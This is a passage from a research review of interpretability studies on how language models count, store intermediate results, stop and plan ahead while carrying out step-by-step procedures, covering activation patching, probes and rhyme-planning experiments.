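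A simple classifier then used the activations at the end of a record, or at the end of a list item in the trace, to predict which of the ten it was. It was right 46% of the time without thinking and 98% with thinking, where guessing would give 10%. However, the 98% comes from 30 passages that the researchers selected because Qwen's traces were correct, complete and numbered. The visible number next to each item may have helped the classifier. Across all the traces, accuracy with thinking was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma, compared with 46% and 40% without. Thinking does make the running position easier to read from the activations, but by much less than the difference between 46% and 98% suggests.

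### Is there an internal counter?

Shan and colleagues then switched off the heads that pick out the next record while the models were in thinking mode. This raised the rate of failing to list that record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers raised it by 10 points or less. The final count was always wrong with the selected heads off, but it was also often wrong with the other heads off, so part of the error came from general disruption. These figures come from ten passages for each model.

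Another experiment is similar to changing `i` in a program. The researchers used traces in which the model listed the records without numbering them. They replaced the activations from the third record, for example, with those from the fourth. The text still showed that the model had listed three records. If the activations store the model's place in the list, it should now skip the fourth record and write the fifth.

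Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. When the researchers put an item's own activations back as a control, Qwen never made the same skip and Gemma made it twice. After skipping a record, the models nearly always wrote the correct next one without further intervention. When given activations from an earlier item instead, Qwen repeated the record it had just listed in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma in 22, although Qwen usually failed to continue correctly after that.

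This is good evidence that the models use an internal representation of their place, but it doesn't show that they store the place as a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the activations also contain information about the record itself. A model that represents Seoul as the last record it listed could look for the one after it without representing that Seoul was fourth. That would be enough to get through a list, but it wouldn't give the total.

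To find out where the total comes from, the researchers let the model finish its trace, then erased the activations for either the original records or the whole trace. Erasing the records left accuracy unchanged. Erasing the trace reduced it from 97% to 1% in Qwen and from 70% to 15% in Gemma. By that point, the models were relying on their own list. The test erased the whole trace at once, so it doesn't show whether the models read a number stored there or counted the items in the finished list.

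Two small transformers trained from scratch show that a model can learn this behaviour without reinforcement learning. Both had to count certain letters in scrambled passages of Shakespeare. One learned to list the letters it found, without numbering them, before giving the total. It reached 95% accuracy and developed attention heads that moved from one target letter to the next. The other learned to answer directly. It stayed at about 21%, and its heads spread their attention over many letters. Each result comes from a single training run.

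### Written numbers as variables

Models also have to store results and use them later. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on two tasks that need many intermediate results. The model had to multiply multi-digit numbers in one task, and in the other find the path with the largest sum from the top left to the bottom right of a grid, moving only right or down.

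The grid task has a simple step-by-step solution, which is to add each cell's number to the larger of the best totals above it and to its left. The table shows this calculation for the corner of one of the paper's grids. The last column shows the expected results if someone changes the 117 to 187 and every later step uses the new value.

| Row | Numbers in the grid | Best totals | Best totals after the change |
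| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15, 5, 59 | 15, 20, 79 | 15, 20, 79 |
| 2 | 41, 61, 7 | 56, 117, 124 | 56, 187, 194 |
| 3 | 98, 60, 34 | 154, 214, 248 | 154, 247, 281 |

Zhu and colleagues made changes like this in the fine-tuned model's working. They replaced one intermediate number with another of the same length, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted the intervention as successful if the final answer matched what a program would produce from the changed number. It succeeded in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplication cases (74%), and the success rate was higher in the grid task. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in the working for 8493 × 7, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451.

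The written numbers therefore work much like variables, because later steps use whatever value is written. When Serval planted a wrong record number, Qwen3-8B likewise went on counting from it.

The failures show the limits of the analogy. About half were shortcuts, which usually occurred when the model was multiplying by 0 or 1. For instance, the model worked out 7967 × 1000 digit by digit. When the researchers changed a carried digit from 0 to 9, the next digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave 7967000 as the result. It had apparently copied 7967 from the question instead of using the digits it had worked out. A program that assembled the result from those digits would have used the changed value, whereas the model can write a number in its working that has no effect on the result.

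Models trained on written steps without the words around the numbers, such as "carry" and "digit", did about as well as models trained on the full text, or slightly better. Packing all the digits of an intermediate number into one special token also had little effect on multiplication, although it lowered the score by 9 points on one size of grid.

The amount of calculation between stored results did matter. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring grid cells, so that the model had to do up to three steps before storing the next result, accuracy fell to almost zero for values with more than two digits. This fits the argument about serial computation.

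These results all come from one small model that learned a fixed format for each task from about 90,000 examples. Reasoning models write more freely and often recheck earlier steps, so they might notice a planted value and correct it. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the variables are hard to identify in ordinary reasoning, where a result may be spread over a whole sentence rather than held in particular tokens.

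### Counting down to a stopping point

A model running a loop also has to stop at the right point. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, does this. They asked it for sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths up to 10 words, the model was almost always exactly right. At 24 words, it was typically off by a little under four words.

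The researchers copied activations at "-word" in "10-word" from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence into one that asked for a longer sentence. This made the model much more likely to write the final word early. The effect disappeared after layer 18, which suggests that something in that layer reads the target length.

Three attention heads in layer 18 responded strongly to the token that held the length. One responded most in the early part of the sentence, another around the middle, and the third just before the end. Their combined response rose smoothly as the end approached. Inside each head, the signal for the current position best matched the signal for the target length when the position was at or near that length. An earlier study found the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it helps determine when the model breaks a line.

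The countdown also works when the prompt doesn't state the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model random strings of 30 to 50 characters, all the same length within each prompt. They then replaced the activations at the end of the first two strings with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The places in ordinary text where they found a strong countdown signal included the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables.

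This is a plausible mechanism for part of a stopping rule, because tracking the distance to a target length could help a model end a four-letter chunk in the right place. However, the paper doesn't test whether the same heads can count completed steps, such as three reversed chunks, or stop a long reasoning trace. The evidence for the heads is also mostly observational. The interventions changed the length information that the heads read, and the researchers chose the examples from ordinary text because they found them interesting.

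### Letters that arrive one at a time

A model could in principle keep a running count without writing it down. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested this in *Counting on Thinking* by showing seven open-weight models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation. At the end, the model had to identify which of two target letters had appeared more often. In a typical sequence of 40 letters, one appeared 22 times and the other 18. They fixed the model's reply at every earlier turn to "WAIT" so that it couldn't write down a count.

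With thinking off, the models did no better than guessing in most conditions. To see why, Xue and colleagues estimated how much a letter at each position influenced the answer. A model that counts correctly gives every letter the same weight, but these models relied heavily on the last few letters and little on the middle of the sequence. With thinking on, they were more accurate and the weights became nearly equal.

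The traces that the researchers examined suggest one explanation. The model went through the letters in order and wrote down intermediate counts, and some of its attention went to these counts when it produced the final answer. Traces also grew much longer as the number of letters rose, as one would expect if the model recounted the whole sequence each time. There was less support for another possible explanation, that thinking makes the model spread its attention more evenly across the letters when it answers. With or without thinking, the final answer's attention to the original letters was concentrated on the two ends of the sequence.

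Xue and colleagues conclude that thinking probably builds a count that the direct answers lack. They acknowledge that a direct-answer model might already have the count in its activations but fail to use it, as the repeated-token study suggests some models do. They did not probe the activations for a count or change the written counts to see whether the answers changed. The traces are selected examples, and none of the models uses more than 12 billion parameters per token.

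In another experiment, the models played ten games in one conversation with thinking off and learned after each game whether their answer was right. Their answers got worse, and they relied even more on the last letter and became more confident. The feedback didn't teach them to keep a running count.

### Items that all look the same

Thinking helps much less when the items are identical. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested 205 models on counting repeated symbols in sequences of increasing length. The median model gave the exact count most of the time for sequences of up to 50 symbols, and the best model did so up to 627. Among 77 models that could run with thinking on or off, the median difference in this limit between the two modes was zero, even though thinking typically used 224 times as many tokens.

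This seems to contradict Shan and colleagues, who found large gains in every group. The difference is probably due to the items. Each of their records names a different city, so the model can use the trace to see which records it has already listed and then look for the next one. In a row of identical symbols, the model can keep the total by writing "I have counted 40", but nothing in the input shows which symbol is the fortieth. This may also be why the vertical bars in Hasani and colleagues' experiments helped so much, since they divided a uniform list into groups that the model could tell apart, at least by position.

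A separate test in the same study supports this explanation. The models had to track four objects through a series of swaps, a task in which every step includes names. Thinking increased the length of the series that 12 of 13 models could handle, by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting. The researchers also asked two models to copy a row of identical items, which needs no arithmetic, and both failed after a few hundred items.

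The study also looked for the count inside six open-weight models. Probes could read the count at every depth tested, but changing the readable signal at the last token hardly ever changed the answer. In three of the models, changing the signal across all the items, starting from the middle layers, did change the answer. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activations for the last 8 to 12 items with those from a sequence of a different length, then let the count continue. In 10 of 13 cases, gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the total expected if it had continued from the other sequence's count. Two other models did so in fewer than half of the cases. Some models therefore carry a count forward without writing it down, but the signal weakens at about the length where their answers begin to fail.

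When the models failed, they sometimes lost only part of the number. In 32 of 47 errors just beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash's answer was exactly 100 too low. The last digit was always correct, so the model had apparently kept the lower part of the count and dropped a hundred.

Replacing activations also affected Gemma-4-26b on the object-swapping task when it answered directly. With thinking on, the model reread the list of swaps and recovered from the change in 38 of 39 cases. A trace can therefore help a model recover from a damaged internal state if the input contains enough information to work out that state again.

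### Traces that don't match the answer

The wrong counts in the task-modelling study showed that the answer often doesn't follow from the trace. The trace therefore doesn't always hold the working state, and it can look like a procedure without being one. This doesn't undermine the interventions by Shan and colleagues or by Zhu and colleagues, which tested traces that did contain the intermediate results. Most of the mismatches come from a task in which written notes are of little use, so they may be much rarer in procedures with distinct items.

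A model can also reach a correct answer through invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined grade-school mathematics problems and found that the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems needing 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of valid steps when the problem is long. However, training on clean traces substantially improved accuracy on problems unlike those in the training data, so traces can be useful even when the model doesn't always write valid ones.

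Another way to test a written step is to see whether it changes the model's final answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) had models continue 50 times from each step of a response and measured how often they reached the same final answer. Steps that changed this share a great deal were much more common with thinking off than on. Most of a thinking trace may be padding, or the trace may repeat and check its results, which would let the model recover from the loss of any one step. The measure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

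### Shuffled traces

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) presents results that seem to show that the order of steps doesn't matter in a reasoning trace, unlike in a program. The researchers altered finished traces and asked the model for the final answer. Shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing every letter from mathematical traces, which left numbers and symbols, lowered it by 1.3 points. With the prose removed and the lines shuffled, accuracy was still 83%.

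The paper takes this as a sign that models may not need to generate their steps in order, but the experiments don't test that. As in the shuffling test by He and colleagues, the result is probably already somewhere in the finished text. If someone shuffled the lines of working for 3773 × 6821, a reader could still find the line that gives 25,735,633, but couldn't have produced it without first working out the partial products.

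The results do show that a model can extract an answer from a trace without following its argument from beginning to end. They also agree with Zhu and colleagues' finding that numbers matter more than the words around them. To test whether order matters while the model is still working, researchers would have to shuffle a trace before the answer appears in it and let the model continue. For a procedure like chunk reversal, the shuffled lines would still contain "dcba" and "hgfe", but the model would have to work out from the original string which chunk comes next.

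## Does a model plan the whole procedure before it starts?

An internal record of its place tells a model which step it has just finished, but the model may not yet have represented the steps still to come. Take a procedure in which every step is different:

| Step | Instruction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | planet |
| 1 | Reverse the string | tenalp |
| 2 | Delete the first vowel | tnalp |
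| 3 | Move the last letter to the front | ptnal |
| 4 | Double the last letter | ptnall |

Before the model writes "tenalp", its activations might already represent all four operations in order (a full plan), or only the next two or so (a short look-ahead). Or the model might work step by step, using the instructions and the text so far to determine each operation as it reaches it.

### What each hypothesis predicts

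| Test | Full plan | Short look-ahead | Step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe at the start of the trace | Finds all the steps in order | Finds the next few steps | Finds only the first step |
| Change to step 4 while the model is on step 1 | Model carries out the old step 4 | Model carries out the new step 4 | Model carries out the new step 4 |
| More steps than in training | Late steps go missing or change order | Little effect on the order | Little effect on the order |

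A probe could detect step 4 in the model's activations before the model starts the procedure just because attention has copied part of the prompt, so a positive result would need a causal intervention to support it as evidence of planning.

If researchers changed step 4 midway by editing the prompt and running the model again, it would recompute all its activations and could form a new plan. They would instead have to replace only the activations at the words of step 4 and keep those at the tokens the model had already written. A model that had planned the whole procedure could then still double the last letter, because the kept activations would contain the old plan.

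The test with unfamiliar lengths works only when the steps differ. "Reverse every chunk" is a complete plan that takes up the same room however many chunks there are. A list of 40 unrelated operations can't be shortened this way, so a model that stored it in advance might run out of room. Any model will make more mistakes on a longer list, so the useful evidence is whether it omits or reorders the late steps.

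Correct execution doesn't show which hypothesis is right. The user has already done the planning, and the instructions stay in the context window throughout, so a model could write "ptnall" either by holding all four operations from the start or by looking up one line at a time.

### Predicting the answer from the activations

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested how much of a model's future behavior they could predict from its activations while it was thinking. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained with reinforcement learning on their 12 tasks. The smaller model wrote shorter and more regular traces, so they expected it to show about as much planning as a model could manage on these tasks.

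Three of the tasks need many steps:

- In Parity, the model says whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence of up to 100 digits.
- In Cycle, it receives up to 100 one-way links, which form either one loop or two equal loops, and says whether a path leads from one point to another.
- In Subsum, it picks numbers from a list so that no two are neighbours and their sum is as large as possible, then gives the last digit of the sum.

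Each task has a simple procedure, but none of the prompts included one. The other nine tasks cover mathematics, logic, general knowledge and reading.

The probe, called Tele-Lens, passes the activations for one token in one layer through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, which normally turns activations into next-token probabilities. Separate probes were trained to predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens, and the total length of the trace.

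At the start of the trace, the probes did little better than chance at predicting the answers to Parity, Cycle and Subsum. In Parity, they stayed near chance until the count was over. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer near the end of the count, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Digits still to count | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 51% | 52% |
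| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 0 | 97% | 94% |

With one digit to go, the model has a nearly complete count, but that count barely helps predict the answer if the last digit has about an even chance of changing the parity. The chance may be close to even, since the digit to be counted makes up 44% and 64% of the sequences in the paper's two Parity examples. That would explain a figure as low as 51%. To do better, the model would have to take the last digit into account before reaching it, and the probe results show no sign that it did.

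The probe could predict the answer earlier on tasks that depend more on meaning. On commonsense questions and MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it did much better than chance near the start of the trace. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a rough gist. On almost all the tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave with thinking off, and thinking usually improved on those answers.

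The early signal was still useful. The researchers let Qwen3-32B skip its thinking whenever this signal indicated very high confidence. The model skipped thinking on 16% of the commonsense questions, 12% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems, and average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

### Why a plan need not contain the answer

Xu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a short way ahead, but their evidence on final answers supports a narrower conclusion, that models don't work out the result of a long calculation in advance. Someone who intends to count the 7s in a sequence from left to right has a complete plan but doesn't know whether the total will be even. Similarly, in the string example, a model could represent the step "double the last letter" from the start without representing its result, "ptnall", which depends on the three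 earlier steps.

The serial-computation argument also makes the chance-level results unsurprising. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B scored 47% on Parity, 45% on Cycle and 8% on Subsum, all slightly below the rates for guessing. With thinking on, it scored 81%, 97% and 95% on the same tasks. If the model could work out the answers before its trace began, it should have scored much higher with thinking off.

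The probes for upcoming tokens come closer to testing whether the model represents later steps. In the 7B model, the correct token was among the probes' top five predictions more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead. The probes could predict tokens further ahead in Parity and Cycle, where the traces follow a regular pattern. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B. But eight tokens is a very short distance in a reasoning trace. One line of Qwen's working on a Parity problem, which notes that the thirteenth digit is not a 7 and that the count remains 8, is longer than that, so the probes couldn't show whether the model represented the step after next.

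The results on trace length are also hard to interpret. The probes predicted it well for Parity and Subsum in the trained model but badly for Cycle and most other tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the successes to a shortcut, because the trace in these two tasks grows with the length of the input. A model following a supplied list of steps could use the same shortcut, based on the length of the list. In Cycle, the length of the trace depends on how many links separate the two points, which the model can't compute without following them, so the probes could fail there even if the model had a good plan.

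The study is therefore evidence against a plan that specifies the wording or the results far in advance. Its probes could all have missed a plan that contained only the operations.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Poetry offers better evidence that a model can represent something several words before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a non-reasoning model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have started the second line before choosing a rhyme and found one only at the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

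To find out, the researchers used a replacement model, which approximates part of Claude's computation with 30 million features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or idea. At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

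The researchers then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different transition, one that suited "habit". In another test, they suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green". This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break, not at other tokens.

They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem whose first line ends in "light", Claude's original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote a line about a meadow instead, so the injection changed the content of the whole line.

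This is strong evidence that the model planned in particular poems, but the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their tools miss some plans. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are ones where it worked.

The rhyme was only one line away, and the model chose it itself. The result makes it plausible that a model looks a few steps ahead when it follows a procedure. It doesn't show that a model can hold 20 different operations in order, or that it would do so when the prompt already lists them.

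### Rhymes in open-weight models

Later studies of open-weight models distinguish two parts of this behaviour. In forward planning, the model's activations represent a later word before the model writes it. In backward planning, that word influences the words that lead up to it. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" first has to write "an" rather than "a".

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning ahead in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers steered the models using the average difference between activations for different rhymes or answers. This changed the rhyme or answer and also affected the words before it.

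*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found weaker evidence of backward planning in Qwen3. In the larger models tested (8 to 14 billion parameters), steering changed both the rhyme and the words in the middle of the line. But the new middle words contributed little to the new rhyme. When the models continued from those words without steering, they returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time.

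Steering can also exaggerate how much a model relies on a plan, because it adds a signal that may be stronger than the model's own. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested both whether a natural signal existed and whether the model used it. In Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and more accurately in larger models. But swapping activations between runs showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on that signal. In that model, the information that determined the rhyme moved from the rhyming word in the first line to the line break at around layer 30.

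The other models presumably produced the rhyme another way, perhaps by referring back to the first line when they reached the rhyming word. That would be a small-scale version of working step by step.

Finding a feature for a future word doesn't establish that the feature represents a plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out that a feature that makes a model write "rabbit" may do so immediately, without making "rabbit" the goal of the line. In one test on open models, the researchers steered toward a word throughout the line. That word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them, and the steering never redirected the rhyme.

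### Two planning abilities

Thinking may help a model work out what one step does without helping it survey all the possible routes. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,040 questions from ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with eight kinds of question about formal planning problems, such as moving packages between places by plane.

Some questions are about single steps, such as which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or which step in a plan is the first invalid one. Others are about all possible sequences of actions, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must become true in every successful plan.

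The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. In the version they chose, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, each b is the question's difficulty on that ability, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.95 and 0.10, the model answers correctly 9.5% of the time. This two-ability version gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, although versions with three or four abilities predicted held-out answers slightly better.

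Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which means judging whether an action is possible and what it would change. They call the second structural enumeration, which means working out what can be reached from the starting point and what every route to the goal must pass through. They tested Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with up to 27 billion parameters. The table shows how each condition changed the estimated abilities, compared with thinking turned off.

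| Condition | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking on | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent that kept notes in files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

In the formula, an increase of 1.81 would raise a factor from 50% to 86%, while a decrease of 0.39 would lower it from 50% to 40%. Larger models were also much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B's overall accuracy on 800 of the questions from 48% to 62%, and the agent scored 54%.

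The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the worked examples in the prompt included reasoning when thinking was on and only answers when it was off. Some of the structural questions were also so hard that almost every attempt failed, which makes an improvement difficult to detect.

Another experiment supplied the results of the search that was difficult for the models. On questions about whether a fact could ever become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 57% with thinking alone and 70% when it received a complete list of the facts that could. When it had to write a program to produce such a list, it scored 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or searched it incorrectly. Missing information explains only part of the weakness, because the complete information didn't help with facts that every plan requires and only raised the score from 7% to 10% on actions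 that might never become possible.

The researchers also trained a probe to judge from Qwen3.5's activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments, and 88% of the time on questions about what an action would change. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples, but the activations evidently contained useful information in some cases where the model answered wrongly.

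A supplied procedure removes most of the need for structural enumeration, because someone else has already chosen the steps. The model then relies mainly on operational reasoning, where thinking appears to help. This fits the larger gains from reasoning on long execution tasks, but it doesn't show that thinking models store the whole procedure. The two abilities are summaries of patterns of right and wrong answers, and a model could have either without representing later steps in advance.

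### Changing the instructions instead of the position

The interventions on internal counters and stored values can't show which hypothesis is correct either. If researchers move a model's place forward and it skips a record, it might be going back to the passage for each record, or it might be following a full plan from the wrong place. Both kinds of model would also continue calculating from a wrong total that researchers had planted.

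A more decisive experiment would change one of the remaining instructions while keeping the position and the intermediate results the same. In the four-step example, researchers could wait until the model has written "tenalp", then replace the activations for "double the last letter" with those for "delete the last letter". If the final string were "ptnall", the model must have kept the old instruction somewhere else, whereas "ptna" would mean it must have used the new one, which would count against a full plan fixed at the start. Repeating the test with the replacement made one step later each time would show how many steps ahead the model's plan is fixed.
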